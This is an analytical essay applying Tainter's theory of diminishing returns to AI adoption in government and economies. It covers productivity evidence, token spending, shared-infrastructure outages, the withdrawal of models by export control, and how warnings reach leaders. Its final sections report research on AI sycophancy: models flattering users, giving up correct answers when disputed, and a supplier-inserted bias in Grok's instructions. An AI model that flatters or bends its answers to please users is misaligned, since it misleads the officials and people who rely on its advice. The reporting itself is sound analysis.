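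Between the commit and the release, people still had to review, test and decide. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces and the human work that follows it is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean the two only work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and a high one would mean more of either can make up for less of the other. In the standard formula, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of (½x^−3 + ½h^−3)^(−1/3), where x is the AI-assisted input, h is the human input, and the equal weights are assumed here for simplicity. Starting from x = h = 1, doubling x raises output by about 21%, and making x infinite raises it by only about 26%.

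The gains shrank at the reviewing and releasing stages, where a software team does much of its coordinating. The study therefore suggests that AI greatly increases what individuals produce but adds much less to what the whole system delivers, which is closer to making labourers faster than to raising φ. The study also has gaps that matter for governments. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, they did not cover most of the software that organisations write for their own use, and they warn that the figures may not apply to other fields.

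*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) is even less encouraging. It covers open-source projects rather than individual developers, and reports no reliable jump in activity when a project adopted coding agents. Average commits per project fell from 19.2 to 7.7 a month. This may be compatible with the finding about individual developers, because a developer can make more commits in total while spreading them over more projects, and many projects slow down with age.

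### Cheaper tokens and bigger bills

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine used less coal for a given task, yet coal consumption had soared. Economists call this a rebound. When an input becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which reduces the saving or even raises total spending.

AI spending has followed the same pattern. Companies pay for AI by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word. The consultancy Bain estimates that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450% (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*). By that estimate, companies used 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price, so their spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

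Spending also rose for reasons other than lower prices. Bain's analysts say that companies moved up to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and that agents use more tokens per request because they take on harder tasks. Spending more on more valuable work doesn't show that returns are falling. If a council halves the cost of checking an application and then checks 5.5 times as many, the extra spending is worthwhile only if the extra checks find problems.

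Human work shows signs of a rebound too. Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026) reports that an eight-month study of a technology company of about 200 people found that AI led employees to produce more instead of reducing their work. Rogelberg also cites a near doubling of call-centre employment in the Philippines over ten years and a 10% rise in the number of American radiologists. Most of that decade came before generative AI was in wide use, so these two cases mainly show that demand can grow faster than automation removes work.

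All this weakens the claim that AI will replace costly administrators but doesn't refute it. One Nvidia vice-president said that computing for his team cost far more than its employees did, but his team does deep learning, so it is hardly typical. A company can also cut back on AI more easily than Rome could give up a province. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months, then capped monthly spending at $1,500 per employee. A similar kind of limit kept the warriors in Guzmán's simulation from outgrowing the food supply.

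### What AI absorbs and what the economy gets back

The largest cost is capital. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout of data centres, power systems and chips will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* adds that a growing part of the money comes from forms of debt that hide the risk.

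If this investment must earn 10% a year to cover interest and wear, the finished buildout would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year, or nearly 3% of the GDP that the projection implies. The required return is probably higher than 10%, because chips become outdated quickly.

Other people also bear some of the cost. In *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy*, Brainard (2025) argues that AI's demand for capital makes borrowing more expensive and crowds out investment elsewhere. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), reports that AI-driven demand has pushed up prices over the past two years and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result. Even a water company that uses no AI could bear some of the cost of AI complexity if more expensive loans led it to postpone replacing its pumps.

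GDP is a bad guide to the return on AI during the buildout, because it counts a data centre as output when it is built, even if the centre never does anything useful. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, and that the buildout and the stock market boom together have raised it by about 0.6%. Both figures reflect spending, but Tainter's question is about gains in productivity. Furman, a former White House economic adviser, describes the signs of such gains as "debatable and not large".

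In July 2026 Furman thought that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and equipment yields, was falling in 2026. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find only small effects from AI and think that the recent pickup in American productivity has causes that predate generative AI.

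Optimists reply that it is too early to tell. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford researcher's view that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms reorganise around it, then raises it. Furman's account of individual firms fits this. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no gains yet, most have hardly begun, and perhaps 10% have made substantial gains. If the rest catch up, today's averages understate what AI will return. On balance, the national figures show a large, certain cost and a small, uncertain benefit, which is consistent with the early stage of either a successful or a failed investment.

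Energy is a more direct test of Tainter's idea, because he argues that complexity ultimately takes energy to sustain. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2026) proposes tracking GDP per unit of energy. When England and Wales adopted coal and steam, this ratio fell from about $0.21 to $0.11 per kilowatt-hour and later recovered only to about $0.13. Electrification and microelectronics brought no such fall. Contucci and colleagues fear that AI resembles steam, since companies adopted it for profit before anyone understood its efficiency, but they allow that AI could also save energy in factories, transport and power grids. They do not yet have figures that isolate AI's effect.

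In England, the return on each unit of energy nearly halved, but the country grew richer rather than collapsing because it had plenty of coal. A falling return on energy becomes dangerous when energy is scarce, so an assessor should consider the ratio together with the country's spare generating capacity.

### Research yields

Tainter counted science among the activities whose returns were falling. According to Astral Codex Ten's reviewer, he showed that patents per American scientist declined fairly steadily during the twentieth century. He also cited a survey of 50 countries in which inventions per scientist and engineer fell almost everywhere between the late 1960s and the late 1970s. Patents are a crude measure, since a trivial one counts as much as the transistor. But it is plausible that returns fall because researchers do the cheap experiments first, leaving questions that need more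 expensive equipment, such as machines ten kilometres long.

If AI reversed this trend, it would matter more than any office savings, because new knowledge can raise the whole curve. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of invention. The light bulb added to growth only until everyone had one. The electric dynamo added to growth for longer because it led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more productive. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope, but note that economies have always been slow to absorb technologies this important.

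The case for the microscope has become stronger since they wrote. In 2025 they could cite AI's results on competition-level mathematics, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Results per researcher have clearly gone up in part of mathematics. But the return has risen only if results per dollar, including the cost of computing, have gone up too, and published figures are rarely enough to calculate that. Mathematics also has an advantage over most of science because a computer can check a proof. A new drug still has to be tested in the laboratory and then in patients, so more ideas for drugs may only mean a longer wait for testing.

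The evidence from the social sciences is thinner. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers, 20% of whom had adopted coding agents. It found that users post more working papers, but researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use the agents, so some of the difference may reflect who adopts them. Papers also have the same weakness as patents, and reading them takes people's time.

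### Whether AI makes removal cheap

AI could plausibly help a government to simplify. It can read an entire body of regulations, find rules that duplicate each other and draft the repeal. Evidence that this is happening on any scale is hard to find. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article on the GitHub study, suggests using AI to reduce the red tape around approvals, but this is advice to managers rather than evidence that governments are simplifying, and speeding up an approval doesn't remove the requirement to get one.

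AI makes it easier to find and redraft rules, but the obstacles to simplification mostly lie elsewhere. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, apply Tainter's work to digital technology and describe three things that prevent a society from returning to a simpler system. People become attached to a system and then cannot take part in ordinary life without it. A network becomes more useful as more people join, so anyone who leaves it alone gives up more. And elites resist giving up arrangements that support their power. Girard et al. want a smaller digital sector and excluded articles that took growth for granted, so their review is little evidence of how often simplification succeeds. It sometimes does, as it did in Byzantium.

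AI may even weaken the pressure to simplify. Staff who fill in a 40-page form by hand have a reason to complain about it, but they lose that reason when software completes the form in seconds. The office then keeps both the form and the software, and the software's code may be another burden if nobody on the staff understands it.

### What to measure

The quantity to watch is the marginal return, which is the change in useful output that followed the latest addition, divided by the change in full cost. An average can hide a fall in this return. Suppose a permit office makes 1,000 correct decisions a month for $100,000. It adds an AI system and makes 1,300 for $115,000, so each extra decision costs $50. A year later it adds a second system to monitor the first and makes 1,350 for $130,000, so each of the 50 extra decisions costs $300. The average cost is now $96 per decision, which is still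 lower than at the start, so the manager can truthfully report that AI has saved money.

"Useful output" should mean something the public receives, such as a correct permit or a treated patient, because the GitHub study shows that counts of intermediate work can rise much more than results do. "Full cost" should include computing, electricity, the hours staff spend checking and correcting the system, and whatever the office pays to keep a manual fallback. A similar office that did not make the change gives a baseline, since output might have risen anyway. The assessor can then suspend one rule or layer for a month, where that is safe. If results stay the same, its return was close to nothing, and if they improve, its return was negative. The assessor can also count how many rules and systems the office has abolished for each one it has added, which is the simplest test of whether AI is making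 removal easier.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Allen, 2026) summarises public data for the United States as a whole. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. Growth that returned to the higher rate and stayed there after data-centre construction slowed would be good evidence of rising returns, especially if total factor productivity and GDP per unit of energy rose as well. If returns were falling, AI would take a growing share of investment and electricity for years while these measures stayed flat. The J-curve makes the results harder to judge, because anyone can explain a disappointing year by saying that the gains will come later. A government can guard against this by writing down, before it spends anything, what improvement it expects and by what date.

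## Finding the points whose failure stops many services

An AI system can repay its full cost every year and still be what engineers call a single point of failure, a part whose loss stops everything around it because nothing else can do its work. Measuring returns will not reveal this weakness, because it causes no trouble until the system fails. The palace states of Late Bronze Age Greece are a standard historical example, though one that is easy to overstate.

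### What the palaces ran

From about 1400 to 1200 BCE, kings ruled parts of Greece from palaces such as Mycenae, Pylos and Thebes. Their officials kept accounts on clay tablets in a script called Linear B. Most of the surviving tablets cover a single year at each palace, but they still show how closely officials managed some kinds of work.

Halstead, in *The Mycenaean Palatial Economy*, reconstructs the system from these accounts. At Knossos on Crete, which Halstead treats as similar to the mainland palaces, officials tracked 80,000 to 100,000 sheep, more than 60,000 of them kept for wool. They set targets for wool and lambs, checked what came in and restocked the wool flocks from separate breeding flocks. Craft workers received measured amounts of raw material and had to deliver a set quantity of cloth, bronze goods or perfumed oil. Pylos had about 4,000 dependants. Most held land from the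 palace, but roughly a third lived on food rations, including the women who made textiles, who got their wool, orders and meals from the same administration.

The Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BCE, and nobody rebuilt them. Deger-Jalkotzy (1996), in *On the Negative Aspects of the Mycenaean Palace System*, contrasts them with the palaces of Minoan Crete, which lasted more than 500 years, and puts much of the blame on the Mycenaean system itself. Its economy was so specialised and so reliant on foreign trade that a bad harvest or a blocked sea route could upset it. The palaces' territories were too small to feed all their dependants, and the palaces had eliminated any secondary centres there that might have taken over. So when the centre was struck, whatever the cause, the whole system fell "like a house of cards".

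Other evidence suggests the palaces controlled less than this. Halstead finds that regional and local centres collected most taxes, and that the palace took little interest in how villages produced the flax or honey they owed. The palace at Pylos used huge quantities of pottery, yet its accounts hardly mention potters, and they omit beans and lentils, although charred remains show people grew both. Nakassis, Galaty and Parkinson, in *State and Society*, describe palace control as selective. Officials monitored perfumed oil and bronze directly and pottery only indirectly, and left most stone toolmaking alone.

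Local tax collection weakens the idea that the palace ran everything, but it doesn't refute Deger-Jalkotzy's main point. A district office that gathered flax could do part of the palace's work, but it probably lacked the tin stores, foreign contacts and claim to rule that it would have needed to replace the palace.

The aftermath fits this reading. Regions without palaces carried on, and elsewhere the losses were mostly of things the palaces had run themselves, including their administration and writing. Pottery even became more varied. Provincial potters had copied palace styles before the fall, but some decades after it, according to Deger-Jalkotzy, each region had its own style, the regions were exchanging decorated vases, and foreign trade had resumed. Cloth rarely survives in the ground, so it is much harder to tell how the weavers fared. An assessor who measured only the palaces' share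 of the economy would have missed the danger, because it was more important to know which functions only the palaces performed.

### Contagion, critical-node loss and synchronous failure

A failure can spread through a connected system in at least three ways. In contagion, a shock passes from one member to the next, as when a bank that cannot pay its debts ruins the banks that lent to it. In a critical-node loss, one heavily connected part fails and disables the rest, as when a key transmission link fails and blacks out a region. In a synchronous failure, several stresses strike within a short time and make each other worse. These can combine, since losing a critical node may start a contagion.

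The "house of cards" account describes the loss of a critical node inside a single palace state. The Hittite empire and many trading cities across the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades of the Greek palaces, but the evidence does not show with any confidence that the loss of one key city brought down the others. Establishing this would require knowing the order in which the cities fell. Ugarit, a port in what is now Syria, probably fell by about 1185 BCE and Troy by about 1180, but both dates are estimates. Archaeologists have dozens of radiocarbon dates for Megiddo, and they still place the end of its Bronze Age city anywhere from 1177 to 1130 BCE or later. Even a secure date for a fire might not show when a city stopped functioning. The Hittite royal family, for example, seems to have left its capital well before it was destroyed.

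Synchronous failure fits the evidence better. In 1996, Deger-Jalkotzy wrote that science had not confirmed a drought. Lake sediments and cave stalagmites have since revealed one that lasted between 150 and 300 years, though its severity varied widely by place. A series of earthquakes also struck over about 50 years. Hungry people moved, and some turned to raiding. Each city that fell left the others with less trade to tax, and probably left more people with no living except piracy.

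This chain is plausible, but the label "synchronous failure" fits almost any collapse with several causes. Distinguishing the types of failure is still useful because each needs a different defence. Guarding or duplicating a critical node does little against a contagion that could start anywhere, and stopping one requires a way to cut links. Withstanding several stresses at once requires spare capacity that the first stress has not already used up.

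### Why links help until they don't

During the drought, Egyptian officials in Canaan, which Egypt then controlled, expanded farming and grew more grain to supply the harder-hit north. Ugarit's king wrote to the pharaoh asking for grain to save his people. Raiders also used the sea routes that could bring such help. Like links between banks, these routes could help cities withstand small shocks but could also spread large ones.

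Suppose ten AI suppliers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and customers can switch freely. If one fails, the other nine take on its customers and run at 89%. If two fail, the remaining eight run at 100%. If three fail, the remaining seven would need 114% of their capacity, so all of them are overloaded. If customers could not switch, three failures would leave the other seven suppliers, and 70% of customers, unharmed.

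The threshold depends on how much capacity is idle. If the suppliers normally ran at 60% of capacity, four could fail before the rest reached their limit. Suppliers can also stop the cascade (the spread of a failure from one system to others that depend on it) by limiting use or turning away new customers. That protects their existing customers, but a hospital that planned to switch suppliers in an emergency may be refused service.

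### The arithmetic of shared parts

Buyers who worry about outages usually sign up a second or third provider. This works very well if the providers' faults are independent. If three such providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year, all three will be down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000000125 of the time, or about 4 seconds a year.

If all three providers also rely on one data centre or network that is down 0.1% of the time, they will all be down together for almost 9 hours a year. That is about 8,000 times as long as if they failed only independently, even though the shared part is down for a fifth as long as any one provider. Adding a fourth and a fifth provider that rely on the same part would not shorten these outages. Such an outage is a common-mode failure, in which apparently separate systems fail together because they share a component, a supplier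 or a flaw.

Sharing a supplier can still make each service more reliable. If 100 hospitals each run their own system and each system is down 1% of the time, a hospital loses about 88 hours a year. If they all move to one supplier that is down 0.1% of the time, each loses only about 9. The move is clearly better for each hospital, but for the country it replaces frequent small failures, when a neighbouring hospital can usually take the patients, with rare failures that hit every hospital at once, when no neighbour can. A hospital director and a health minister could therefore reasonably disagree about the move even with the same figures.

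Large suppliers also have ways to recover that a hospital's own server room lacks. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a network fault that raised errors on two Claude models on 26 and 27 March. Engineers fixed it by moving the work to healthy equipment elsewhere. A customer using one of these models as the only backup for the other would still have had more errors, because the two models shared a network.

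### 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, failed in overlapping hours on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. Claude's errors lasted from 6:26 to 9:16 a.m. Pacific time, according to Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status log, *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). Grok was out for three hours and 37 minutes, as eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports, and came back at about 10:05.

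ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI traced it to a routing error that started at about 7:43 and applied a fix at about 8:17, but more errors followed. All three services were therefore failing at once for at least half an hour.

The companies' explanations differed. OpenAI blamed its routing error, and Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue that it did not describe further. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had gone down. It apologised to its affected "compute partners" without naming them (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*).

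Anthropic is a likely candidate. In May it had agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Given this contract and the nearly identical starting times, a shared data centre is the best explanation for the Claude and Grok outages. It fits less well with Anthropic's statement that the new capacity would directly help its Pro and Max subscribers, because the outage also affected the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Neither company has confirmed the link.

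ChatGPT's outage is harder to explain. The big cloud companies reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were normal, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, like the seven remaining suppliers in the calculation above. The delay of about an hour is consistent with this explanation, but OpenAI blamed routing rather than demand, and nobody has published traffic figures that would show whether this happened.

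The overlap could have been a coincidence, but the estimated odds depend heavily on the assumptions. With the figures used earlier, three independent providers are all down for about 4 seconds a year. If a typical outage lasts three hours, a triple overlap lasts about one hour on average, so one should happen roughly every 900 years, which makes coincidence look unlikely. However, the assumed rate of 0.5% allows less than 4 hours of downtime a month, and Claude alone had 3 hours 24 minutes of trouble on 24 August, according to Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026), and nearly 3 hours more on 3 September. These were raised error rates, so many requests may still have succeeded. Doubling the rate to 1% shortens the wait to a little over a century. If faults also cluster in the busiest quarter of the week, it falls to about seven years.

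So all three outages could quite possibly have coincided by chance, though the case for a shared cause is good for two of them and weak for the third. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* likewise found that the providers had identified no common cause. A customer cannot determine much more from outside. The analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that, without a clear cause, companies cannot judge how concentrated their risk is or how likely a repeat is.

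### A loss by political decision

Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, became unavailable on 12 June 2026 even though nothing had broken. The US Commerce Department had used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to order the company to cut off foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including those living in the United States. Just Security, a website on law and security, calls that breadth unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

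The department relaxed the order in stages. About two weeks later it allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most users had been without the models for more than 400 hours. At the rate calculated above, the shared data centre would take almost half a century to cause that much downtime.

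How users coped is much less clear. Fable 5 had been open to the public for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026), so few organisations had had time to rebuild their work around it. The order named only the two newest models, and customers could fall back on older ones. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but their letter doesn't show that any essential function stopped. Other firms faced extra work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality.

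The episode therefore tested a serious weakness only mildly. A withdrawal after two years of use, when older models had gone out of service and staff had forgotten the previous procedure, could do far more harm. Spare data centres would not help, because the equipment would still be working. A second American supplier might not help either, because the same department can issue the same kind of order to both. A model downloaded to the customer's own machines is harder to withdraw, though a government can restrict that too.

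The probability of another such order is hard to estimate from one case. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes this as the first use of export controls to control access to an AI model. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power here but no coherent standard for using it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, goes further and sees an emerging de facto licensing system. If so, clearer rules might eventually make interruptions easier to foresee, even if the government kept the power to cause them.

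### When many institutions rely on one model

A model that keeps running but gives the same wrong answer everywhere is also a common-mode failure. It is harder to see than an outage, and institutions may not notice it for months.

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 1,000. If they all use the same model on the same data, they refuse the same people, and one creditworthy applicant in ten cannot borrow from any of them. Each bank is as accurate as before, but applicants wrongly refused by one can no longer expect another to accept them.

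There is little direct research on how far this extends to essential services. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision procedures. Their analysis is conceptual, with no measurements, and they stress that such correlation does not by itself lead to an existential catastrophe. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) argue in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* that the dominance of a few advanced models and datasets amplifies systemic risk. Their report is about the environment and takes this point from earlier literature without testing it.

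An assessor can get better evidence for a particular service in a few days by running 1,000 old cases, whose correct outcomes are known, through both the main model and the proposed backup. If each model gets 50 wrong and the mistakes are independent, they should share only two or three. If they share 30, the backup repeats most of the main model's errors, even if another company sells it. Some overlap is normal because some cases are hard for everyone, so the assessor can ask experienced staff to decide the cases both models got wrong, without seeing either model's answer. If the staff get most of them right, the two models have a common flaw that people could catch.

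### Drawing the map

A map of dependencies finds shared parts before they fail. For an operation that runs on AI, it takes five steps:

1. List the essential functions and how long each can stop before it causes serious harm.
2. For each function and each backup, write down who supplies the model, and then who supplies the cloud service, chips, electricity and network behind it.
3. Write down whose legal permission the operation needs in order to keep using the model.
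4. Mark every name that appears more than once.
5. Suppose that each marked name is gone, and ask what else fails.

Here is a shortened map for an imaginary county in Europe:

| Function | Model | Data centre | Network | Legal permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | Supplier A | Centre 1 | Carrier X | United States |
| Backup for scans | Supplier B | Centre 1 | Carrier Y | United States |
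| Ambulance dispatch | Supplier C | Centre 2 | Carrier X | United States |

If Centre 1 fails, the county loses both ways of reading scans, even though it has three suppliers and would probably describe itself as well diversified. If Carrier X fails, dispatch stops and the scans move to their backup, provided someone has tested the switch. An American export order could stop all three functions even though every machine would still work.

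A failure can affect services that don't appear in the table. If dispatch stops, more people may drive themselves to hospital, where they will need scans. Staff may be unable to switch to the backup if they have to sign in through a service at Centre 1. Other counties may also have chosen Supplier B as their backup, and would then all call on it in the same hour. The county should ask Supplier B how much capacity it has reserved for them, since a contract that only grants access may be of little use that day.

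Shared parts also differ in how soon their loss matters. A power cut stops a data centre within minutes if its own generators fail. A halt in chip deliveries leaves today's service running, but problems build up over months as equipment wears out and demand grows. A hidden defect in a widely used chip could disrupt services much sooner. If the county records the likely delay next to each marked name, it can deal first with those whose loss would leave no time to improvise.

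The hardest part is finding out what the first supplier itself depends on. In its May announcement, Anthropic listed agreements with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, with Fluidstack, and with SpaceX, and it runs Claude on three families of chips. This provides a good deal of redundancy, meaning spare capacity that can take over when other parts fail. But a customer can't tell from this which data centre handles its requests, or whether the others have room to take them. If a supplier won't say, it is safer to mark the part as shared until there is evidence that it isn't.

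The map also goes out of date quickly. If a customer who used Claude with Grok as a backup had drawn this map in April 2026, they would have had no reason to mark Memphis as shared, because Anthropic didn't sign the contract for Colossus 1 until the following month.

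## Checking whether bad news reaches decision-makers and leads to action

A map of dependencies is of little use unless the people who control the budget see it, believe it and act on it. Leaders may never hear of a problem, may hear of it but not believe it, or may believe it but do nothing because other people will bear the damage or because delay suits them. An assessor needs to find out which of these happened, because a better reporting system won't help if leaders already know about the problem and choose not to act.

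### One case of each

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly, and local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, when the real harvest was about 200 million. Small exaggerations could produce an error this large. If a report passes through five levels of administration and each adds 13%, the total comes out 84% too high. The state set its share of the grain by the reported harvest, so a government that meant to take 30% of 375 million tonnes would have taken 56% of the real harvest. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

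Joseph Stalin had much better information in June 1941. Five days before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, his state security chief sent him a warning from a source in German air force headquarters that preparations for an attack were complete. Stalin wrote an obscenity on it and called the source a "disinformer". His disbelief was less absurd than it looks now. Earlier warnings had named dates that passed without an attack, and Britain, which had sent some of them, wanted the Soviet Union in the war.

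Leaders who knew and did nothing are harder to identify, at least in the ancient record. Not long before Ugarit fell, one of its officials wrote to the king that he could get no grain from him and that his own household would die of hunger. Letters about the famine come from the house of Urtenu, a merchant who traded for the state. According to the magazine Archaeology, 650 clay tablets have been found there so far.

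We don't know what the king did next. He may have refused, or he may have had nothing to give, since he was himself begging the pharaoh for grain, so the letter is poor evidence that he didn't care. *Grain Tribute in Hittite Syria and the Fall of Ugarit* (2023) argues that the Hittite empire, Ugarit's overlord, probably made the shortage much worse by demanding vast amounts of grain as tribute. This looks like an elite shifting the burden of a famine onto people with less power, although the Hittites' own archives also record hunger, so they may have pressed Ugarit out of desperation. The letter is still good evidence that a clear, urgent warning addressed to the right person can fail to bring any grain.

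### Why bad news arrives late

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the "dictator's dilemma" in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler who punishes criticism hears less of it, and then can't tell loyal subjects from frightened ones. In July 1959, China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him. Other officials could see that they might be punished too if they reported harvests honestly.

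The problem can reinforce itself. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes a model in which repression makes a ruler safer today but makes losing power later more harmful to the ruler. The ruler therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely. Each step is rational, but the ruler still ends up in an "informational bubble". The model does not depend on the ruler being stupid, so a cleverer ruler would not be enough to fix the problem.

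People hide bad news partly because they fear the ruler and partly because they watch each other. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used the term "preference falsification" for publicly misrepresenting what one privately wants. Suppose ten county heads all know that the harvest has failed. The first will admit it whatever the others do. The second and third will each admit it once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first speaks, so the leader hears one complaint out of ten. Now suppose the second becomes slightly braver and needs only one other person to speak first. The second speaks, then the third, and within days all ten have spoken. A leader who counts complaints would see little sign of trouble and then a sudden crisis, although the harvest was equally bad throughout.

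None of this explains why some leaders have the facts and still wait. The simplest explanation is that they bear the cost of a repair but only a small share of the damage from waiting. If a repair costs a leader C and waiting causes damage D, of which the leader bears a share s, a selfish leader acts only when sD is greater than C. For example, if the repair costs 10 and the damage starts at 100 and doubles every year, a leader who bears 20% of the damage acts at once, while one who bears 5% waits until it reaches 400. This is also one way the rising inequality that Kemp finds before collapses could matter, since leaders can use wealth to reduce their share of the damage.

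Wintrobe and Kuran wrote about whole societies, but the incentives are much the same in a ministry or a power company where one manager can end another's career.

### How AI could get the truth through

An AI adviser has no career, pension or family for a ruler to threaten, and it can bypass the five levels of administration. A system that estimates the harvest from satellite images doesn't need the county head's report, and one that also compares the images with grain prices, rail traffic and hospital admissions is harder to fool. Mao's planners had no such system and could hardly check a province's figure without asking someone in the province.

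These advantages mostly help with the first failure. Better evidence might have moved Stalin a little, since photographs are hard to dismiss as the work of British agents. It would not help with a leader who already knows about the problem. Satellite images can also show that a field is bare, but somebody on the ground still has to find out whether families have eaten.

An automated warning system also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes this as a dilemma for autocrats who use AI to detect threats: a low threshold produces many false alarms and a backlash from the people wrongly repressed, while a high one leaves blind spots. Any government has a milder version of the problem. Suppose an office receives 10,000 reports a month, and 20 of them describe real trouble. A sensitive system that catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the rest will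 raise 518 alarms, of which fewer than 4% are real. A stricter system might raise only 22 alarms, 12 of them real, but miss the other eight reports of real trouble. Staff using the sensitive system learn to dismiss alarms without reading the reports, including those that describe real trouble.

### How AI could make it worse

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like agreement. So training can bias a model's advice towards pleasing the user, even though nobody threatens the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

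*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) compared how 11 leading AI models and humans responded to people who asked for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than humans did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in about half the cases. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, discussing a conflict with a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This last result worries me more for procurement than for personal quarrels, because officials who choose advisers by how much they like them will tend to pick one that flatters them.

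*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models would change their answers to mathematical and medical questions when a user disputed them. The models changed their answer to agree with the user in 58% of cases. The new answer was right in 44% of all cases and wrong in 15%. Giving way to a correct objection may not be a fault, so the 15% is the worrying figure. A minister who wrongly believes the harvest is good might get a model to agree by repeatedly disputing its answer.

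Both studies used models that are now out of date, and neither involved advice to governments. Tests in foreign and military policy have focused more on which policies models favour. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios for the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others, and all treated countries differently, often recommending less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A ministry that switches AI supplier could therefore unintentionally change the foreign policy advice it receives.

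A supplier can also bias the answers on purpose. In February 2025, users asked Grok for its standing instructions, and it revealed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or Grok's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. A government's private system may have no users who would check its instructions this way.

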